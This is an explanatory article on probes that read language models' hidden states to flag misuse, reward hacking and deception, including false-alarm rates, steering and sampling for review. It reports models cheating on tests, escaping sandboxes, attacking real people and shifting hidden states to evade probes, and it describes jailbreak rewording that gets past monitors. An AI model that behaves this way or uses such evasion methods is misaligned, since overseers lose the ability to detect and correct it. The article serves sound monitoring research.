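The Gemini probes read only the user's prompt, so they classify the request and don't predict the answer. A request for an attack counts as positive even if Gemini would refuse it. Google has used the findings to deploy misuse probes in public versions of Gemini.

The main problem for Kramár and colleagues was prompt length. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts padded with computer code. The harmless padded prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. A probe that averages its scores over all the tokens in such a prompt can barely detect a short attack, because a 50-token request makes up only about 1/18,000 of the average. Using the highest token score instead can cause false alarms, because a few of a million harmless tokens will probably score high by chance.

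| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring token for each part of the probe | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| The same, with 20 parts | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

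The method they chose, in the fifth row, looks for a short stretch of text that scores high as a whole. It does nearly as well as the probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train. But it would flag about 12,000 of a million long harmless prompts, so it still needs a second check.

Their second stage works differently from Anthropic's. The system accepts the probe's verdict when the score is very low or very high, and sends only the uncertain cases in between, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. It also reduces the number of calls to Flash, but it means that Flash never checks the probe's confident false alarms.

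To set the thresholds, they also had to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless security question. An operator screening for help with bioweapons might choose very different weights and end up with a different probe.

### Monitoring agents for cheating

False alarms are less of a problem where the behaviour is common. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) describes probes for reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it earns the reward for a task through a shortcut its developers didn't intend, such as copying the answer key. The company, which studies the internal workings of models, tested three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three sets of agent tasks and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs.

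If the probe in the million-exchange example were used at a base rate of 50%, almost 99% of its alarms would be correct. However, Goodfire's count seems to cover a wide range of behaviour, including a model reasoning about hidden tests or copying a known solution from memory. A developer might not want to stop every such run.

Goodfire says its probes catch cases missed by language models that read the chain of thought. It describes the internal signal as accompanying reward hacking and proposes using the probes to pause runs while a hack is in progress, so the alarm would come during the hack rather than before it. Goodfire also suggests using alarms to find broken test environments and impossible tasks that reward cheating, which doesn't require an early alarm.

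OpenAI uses probes as the first of four layers for monitoring its own agents, in a system it described in October 2026. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report on the system, says that OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts the extra false alarms. A language model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the case still looks serious, an investigating agent can read the full history, and for sensitive work a final automated stage compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

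In September this system detected a model using internet address lookups to get out of a supposedly isolated environment. The alarm came within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the July incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In the replay, according to Diario TI, the current monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before the break-in. That alarm came after the misbehaviour had begun but long before the worst of the damage, so a monitor can sometimes prevent harm without forecasting it.

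### Training on a handful of examples

Rare behaviour also makes a probe harder to train. An operator may have five confirmed cases of sabotage and millions of normal transcripts. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that training on many more normal examples than positive ones usually works better than using equal numbers of each.

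They tested this on spam emails, with 1,750 normal examples, and on dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B, with 340 normal examples. With one to ten positive examples, using all the normal ones raised the AUROC of the best probes by an average of about 0.05 on both tasks. At a 1% false-positive rate, using them all raised the detection rate by 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for dishonesty. With 50 or more positive examples, the AUROC gain almost disappeared.

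Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra spam examples based on the few real ones. Doubling the spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones. Adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to fit the style of the model that wrote the examples.

The probes read finished emails and finished answers, so neither task tested forecasting. Spam is also an easy concept for a language model, while sabotage may be harder. Half the test examples were positive, so the results don't show what share of alarms would be correct in real traffic. To find that out, an operator needs a very large set of harmless examples. If 340 harmless examples raise no alarm, the true false-positive rate could still be almost 1%, or almost 10,000 false alarms per million harmless examples.

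### What to do with an alarm

How many false alarms an operator can accept depends on what each one triggers.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Can anyone check the alarm later? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the answer | The user loses a harmless answer | Not if the alarm was a forecast |
| Generate another answer | A delay and some compute | Only if the system finishes the first one |
| Change the model's course | A worse answer or a needless refusal | Usually not |
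| Escalate to a second check | Compute, and perhaps a short wait | Yes, if the model finishes the answer while the system holds it back |
| Log it for review | A reviewer's time | Yes, but the user has already received the answer |

Generating another answer is gentler than stopping, but it can turn the monitor into a filter for answers that fool it. Suppose a prompt leads to harm in 60% of draws, and the monitor catches 90% of harmful answers and flags 1% of harmless ones. If the system draws again until there is no alarm, the user gets a harmful answer 13% of the time:

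(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.99) ≈ 0.13

Stopping at the first alarm would let through only 6%, but more than half of these requests would get no answer. A limit of one or two redraws would be a reasonable compromise.

SafeSwitch is a system that changes the model's course. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, built it from two small probes. One estimates from the end of the prompt whether the request is harmful. The other reads the hidden state after three tokens of the answer and estimates whether the model will comply. SafeSwitch multiplies the two:

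P(harmful answer) = P(harmful request) × P(compliance)

SafeSwitch multiplies two probabilities and intervenes if the product is above 0.5. If the first is 0.9 and the second is 0.3, the product is 0.27 and nothing happens. If the second is 0.8, the product is 0.72, and SafeSwitch adds trained weights to the model's output step, which makes refusal words more likely. Unlike the Anthropic and Gemini probes, SafeSwitch makes a forecast, because most of the answer doesn't exist yet. Han and colleagues report an F1 above 90% for Llama 3.1 8B after three tokens, compared with a little over 85% at the end of the prompt.

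The table compares results without and with SafeSwitch. The sensitive requests are harmless ones that a model might mistake for harmful. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to reference answers on general tasks.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Sensitive harmless requests answered | Preferred on general tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% → 6.6% | 73.5% → 62.5% | 32.6% → 30.6% |
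| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.6% → 11.1% | 70.5% → 61.5% | 37.9% → 34.9% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 71.8% → 9.0% | 74.0% → 54.0% | 28.6% → 27.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 80.9% → 7.6% | 79.0% → 55.5% | 37.7% → 32.2% |

Harmful outputs fell by about 80% overall. Averaged over the four models, the reduction was 88% on the benchmark in the table and 68% on a second one. The main drawback was that the models answered 9 to 24 percentage points fewer of the harmless requests that look dangerous. Without the probes, this drop would be far larger. When the extra weights were always on, Ministral answered only 2% of these requests. Performance on trivia questions barely changed.

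Steering does similar harm when the forecast is wrong, as in the experiment that turned 13 honest agents deceptive. In Xu's pilot, steering blocked 11 of 14 harmful answers and left all 50 harmless ones intact, but 50 answers are too few to rule out damage to one harmless answer in twenty.

For most services, the best first response to a probe's alarm is to escalate to a second check, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Because a false alarm then leads only to another check, the operator can keep the threshold low. Stopping the output at once makes sense only when the next token or tool call could do serious damage and there is no time for a second check.

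### When nobody sees the answer

A reviewer can check an alarm about existing text by reading the text, but when the system blocks an answer because of a forecast, there is no answer to read. Suppose a probe blocks 200 requests in a week. The log would be the same whether 150 of them would have led to harmful answers or only 10 would have, with the model refusing the rest.

In one such error that Han and colleagues describe, their probes predicted that the model would comply with an obviously unsafe request, but it refused. They could see the mistake only because they had a record of what the model wrote without SafeSwitch intervening. In live use, SafeSwitch would also have produced a refusal, so its forecast would have looked correct.

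Retraining the probe on live data makes the problem worse. If the developer counts every blocked request as harmful, the probe's false alarms become training examples, and the next version would repeat them with more confidence. Leaving out the blocked requests would remove the cases where the developer most needs to know what the model would have done. An update that makes the model refuse more often could also make many of the probe's forecasts wrong without anyone noticing.

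The remedy is to run a random sample of the blocked requests in a test setting. The operator gives each request to an isolated copy of the same model, with the same settings but with the monitor's intervention switched off, and no user receives the result. Each request should run several times because the software draws tokens at random. Judges who can't see the probe's score then label the finished answers. If the probe's estimates are accurate, about 70% of the answers should be harmful for requests it gave a 70% chance of harm.

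In the million-exchange example, a sample of 1,000 of the probe's alarms would contain about nine true ones. Finding nine would put the share of correct alarms between 0.4% and 1.7%, which is precise enough to show that the probe can't be allowed to block answers on its own. After the second check only about 186 alarms remain, so the operator could run them all. A shadow deployment can provide the same information before the monitor goes live, if someone labels the answers as well as counting the alarms.

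Misses are harder to measure. Diario TI reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the traffic its probes don't flag to the next layer, partly because it is still testing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. In the example, the probe left about 990,000 exchanges unflagged, 10 of them harmful. A 5% sample would contain almost 50,000 of these exchanges but have a 60% chance of including none of the harmful ones.

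Sampling more heavily just below the threshold would help. If reviewers check one in ten exchanges there and one in a thousand at lower scores, each miss they find adds ten to the estimated total in the first group and a thousand in the second. The estimate is still unbiased, but a single miss found among the low-scoring exchanges can change it greatly.

An agent's run is difficult to replay because a website may have changed, a tool may return something different, or the model may recognise that it is in a test. Instead of replaying the run, an operator can sometimes let the agent continue after the alarm but hold back any action that affects the outside world. For example, if the probe predicted that the agent would report a failed backup as successful, the operator can let it write the report and have a reviewer check it against the backup log before anyone receives it.

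## Does the signal hold when users or training push against it?

A probe's test results carry over to live use only under certain conditions. Live requests have to resemble the test requests, and they stop doing so when users reword them to avoid detection. The model's hidden states have to keep the same meaning, but that meaning may change if developers train the model to get low probe scores. Staged examples of deception also have to resemble real deception, which is doubtful if the model detects signs of a test.

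### Users who reword their requests

Suppose a probe catches 99% of the ways to phrase a harmful request. A user who tries 100 phrasings at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one that it misses (1 − 0.99^100). A user who learns from each attempt could do better, because the 99% rate applies to phrasings picked without regard to the probe's score.

The most reassuring evidence comes from Anthropic's two-stage system, which combines a probe with a text classifier. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break it and found one serious vulnerability, a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts. When Anthropic published the results, no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works for many harmful questions. Participants in an earlier bug bounty had found one in the first version, which had no probe.

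That rate is hard to translate into a determined attacker's chance of success. Testers made 198,000 attempts in 1,700 hours, or about one every 31 seconds, so many were probably small variations on others. Anyone who finds a working method can also share it. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output, but this testing can't confirm that because the testers attacked the whole system, not the probe alone.

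Kramár and colleagues are more pessimistic about the Gemini probes. They write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence. Research they cite found that attackers can get past most existing defences if they know how those defences work. The table shows the share of requests for help with cyberattacks that three of their detectors missed.

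| Type of request | Chosen probe | Simple averaging probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and plainly worded | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| With known jailbreaks added | 2.4% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
| Spread over several messages | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Rewritten by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

The chosen probe did very well on known jailbreaks, even though Kramár and colleagues had left them out of its training data. But it missed twice as many of the rewritten requests as the language model did. A second check can't fully make up for these misses, because both companies' systems skip that check when a request's probe score is low enough.

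Neither company's probe predicts the coming answer, so none of these figures apply to forecasts. A probe that predicts the answer from the prompt alone may be easier to evade, since it can't detect harmful text as it starts to appear. In the jailbreak experiment by Luo and colleagues, the successful attacks tended to have the lowest scores.

### Training that rewards a low score

A developer with a good probe for cheating might want to penalise the model in training whenever the probe flags cheating. Booth reports that training on internal signals is taboo among some researchers, who worry that the model can lower the probe's score either by giving up cheating or by changing how its hidden states represent it. Both changes earn the same reward and produce the same low score, so the probe is no longer an independent check.

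To see how this happens, let P(τ) be the probability that the model writes a text τ, and s(τ) the probe's score for that text. The average score is Σ P(τ) s(τ), and a small training step changes it by

Σ s(τ) × change in P(τ) + Σ P(τ) × change in s(τ)

The first sum covers changes in what the model writes, and the second covers changes in the hidden states that give the same text a different score. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Developers can treat each score as a fixed number, which leaves the second sum out of the training update, although the hidden states may still shift as the weights change.

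Goodfire argued for this kind of training in November 2026. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on an arithmetic game in which it had to combine numbers to reach a target. A file contained the target, but the model was instructed not to open it. The model could also succeed honestly by learning that the target was always the lowest number in a range it was given.

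Within ten updates of ordinary reinforcement learning on an arithmetic game, the model went from opening a forbidden file in about 15% of attempts to opening it every time. When the researchers subtracted a probe's score from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96 to 98% of the problems honestly. On chess puzzles it had never trained on, it opened a similar forbidden file in at most 0.4% of cases, compared with 99% for a model trained without the penalty.

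Fel and colleagues also tested the original probes after training. They ran each trained model on a fixed set of labelled texts and applied the original probe to the new hidden states. They did the same in a separate experiment on harmful answers. In the table, "direct adjustment" means that the model was also trained to lower the score by changing its hidden states.

| Behaviour and measure | Original probe before training | Original probe, score used only as a reward | Original probe after direct adjustment | New linear probe after direct adjustment |
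|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

Direct adjustment left the original probes not far above chance. In a longer run on one model, the AUROC for harmful answers fell to 0.30, so the probe usually rated harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. Using the score only as a reward did much less damage, though the cheating probe's average error rate still rose from 2% to at least 10%. The new probes show that the information was still there in a different form. But the texts about cheating came from the model before training, so they can't show whether either probe would detect a new kind of cheating that emerged during training.

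Refitting may not always work. In a toy network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly erased whatever a linear probe could read about one feature. After enough rounds, the network kept using the feature in a form that only a nonlinear probe could read.

Training can use a frozen copy of the model to score its text, since the copy's hidden states don't change. In the harmful-answers experiment, this method cut the harmfulness score from about 0.7 to 0.01, and the original probe still mostly worked. But the model refused 14 to 20% of safe requests that looked dangerous, up from 2%. With longer training, its answers became moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the frozen copy scored as harmless.

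Other evidence suggests that the signal can fail even when the score is used only as a reward. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests. They penalised it whenever a probe fitted on other kinds of data raised an alarm. In most runs, the model still ended up cheating. It first settled on cheats that the probe already missed, and then its hidden states shifted so that the same text scored lower.

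Their reward figures show why a loss of accuracy during training matters. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, and lost 3 if it triggered an alarm. If the monitor catches 90% of cheating, a cheat earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time and triggers a false alarm 10% of the time earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. With the other figures unchanged, cheating earns more on average once the detection rate drops below 75%.

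Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that gave the wrong verdict at random 10% or 30% of the time. These worked at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher, because a real probe's errors follow a pattern that a model can learn to exploit. When the researchers dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, the hidden states did not shift, but in some runs the model still cheated in ways the probe missed.

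The two studies may disagree partly because honest play worked better in Goodfire's game, where the model could learn to win that way almost every time. Wong and colleagues found that even without a monitor, easier problems reduced the share of runs ending in cheating from 100% to 60%. Another possible reason is that Goodfire trained one of its probes on the exact action it wanted to prevent. Both teams used small models. Booth puts Goodfire's at roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems, and Fel and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results hold at frontier scale.

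On this evidence, the critics are right that when a probe supplies the training signal, its low score after training is weak evidence that the behaviour has stopped. But they would be wrong to conclude that no other probe could detect the behaviour.

Pre-generation probes give every answer to a prompt the same score s, so the first sum becomes s × Σ change in P(τ). This equals zero because probabilities always add up to 1. Using the score only as a reward would therefore teach the model nothing about which answer to give. Training can lower the score only by adjusting the hidden states directly, which did the most damage in Goodfire's experiments.

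### Models that suspect a test

Confirmed cases of real deception are scarce, so researchers mostly train deception probes on staged ones. They assume that a model's hidden states look much the same in both. Results from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests new models before release, make this assumption hard to defend. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

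A model can consider that it might be in a test and then behave as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a stricter measure from Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, the share of transcripts in which readings of the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. That share was 43%, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether these choices made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

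A model's belief that it is in a test or simulation can make it behave better or worse. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research edited models' reasoning. Removing mentions of a test made covert misbehaviour more common, and adding them made it rarer. But in a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

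Either effect can spoil the training data. If the model behaves well because the scenario looks like a test, the data will contain few examples of deception. If it misbehaves because the people in the scenario seem fictional, the examples may be closer to role-play than to lying.

The probe may also learn to detect whether the model suspects a test, rather than whether it is lying. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of staged lies and 2% of honest answers from ordinary chat, and the probe responds only to that suspicion. In the laboratory, the probe catches 96% of lies at a 2% false-positive rate. If the model suspects a test in only 2% of its lies outside the laboratory, the probe catches 2% of them.

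Researchers can take the honest examples from the same staged scenarios as the deceptive ones, so that suspicion of a test is equally common in both groups and the probe can't use it as a shortcut for detecting deception. Discarding transcripts that mention a test would not be enough, because models can recognise a test without mentioning it. Even with matched examples, deception appears in the training data only alongside suspicion, so the probe might miss deception when a model does not suspect a test.

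The problem will probably grow with newer models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind UK AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

### Precautions

Developers should keep at least one probe, and the examples used to build it, out of the language model's training, even indirectly. A team that keeps changing the training settings until the probe raises fewer alarms is selecting for models that score low on it, even if the score is never part of the reward.

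A held-out monitor may still fail along with the one used in training. Wong and colleagues also trained their model against a language-model judge, whose accuracy fell by 43% in the runs they examined. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34%. A held-out probe should therefore differ from the training probe as much as possible, for instance by being trained on different examples and reading a different layer.

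After every update to the model, the developer can test the old probe on a fixed set of labelled transcripts and train a new probe on similar transcripts. If the new probe does clearly better, the hidden states have shifted and the old alarm threshold is no longer reliable. If both do badly, Fel and colleagues suggest trying a nonlinear probe, then a different layer, then a separate model that reads the text.

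A fixed test set can't reveal new kinds of misbehaviour, so the developer also needs checks that don't depend on any probe. For a coding agent, these could be hidden tests that it can't overwrite. For jailbreaks, people who know about the monitor should attack it again after each update. In live use, the operator can also count alarms per account, because a user searching for a phrasing that gets past the monitor will often set off several alarms first.

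The best test cases for deception are confirmed incidents from real use. There may be only a handful, so it makes sense to keep them out of the training data and use them to check whether a probe trained on staged lies can detect real ones.
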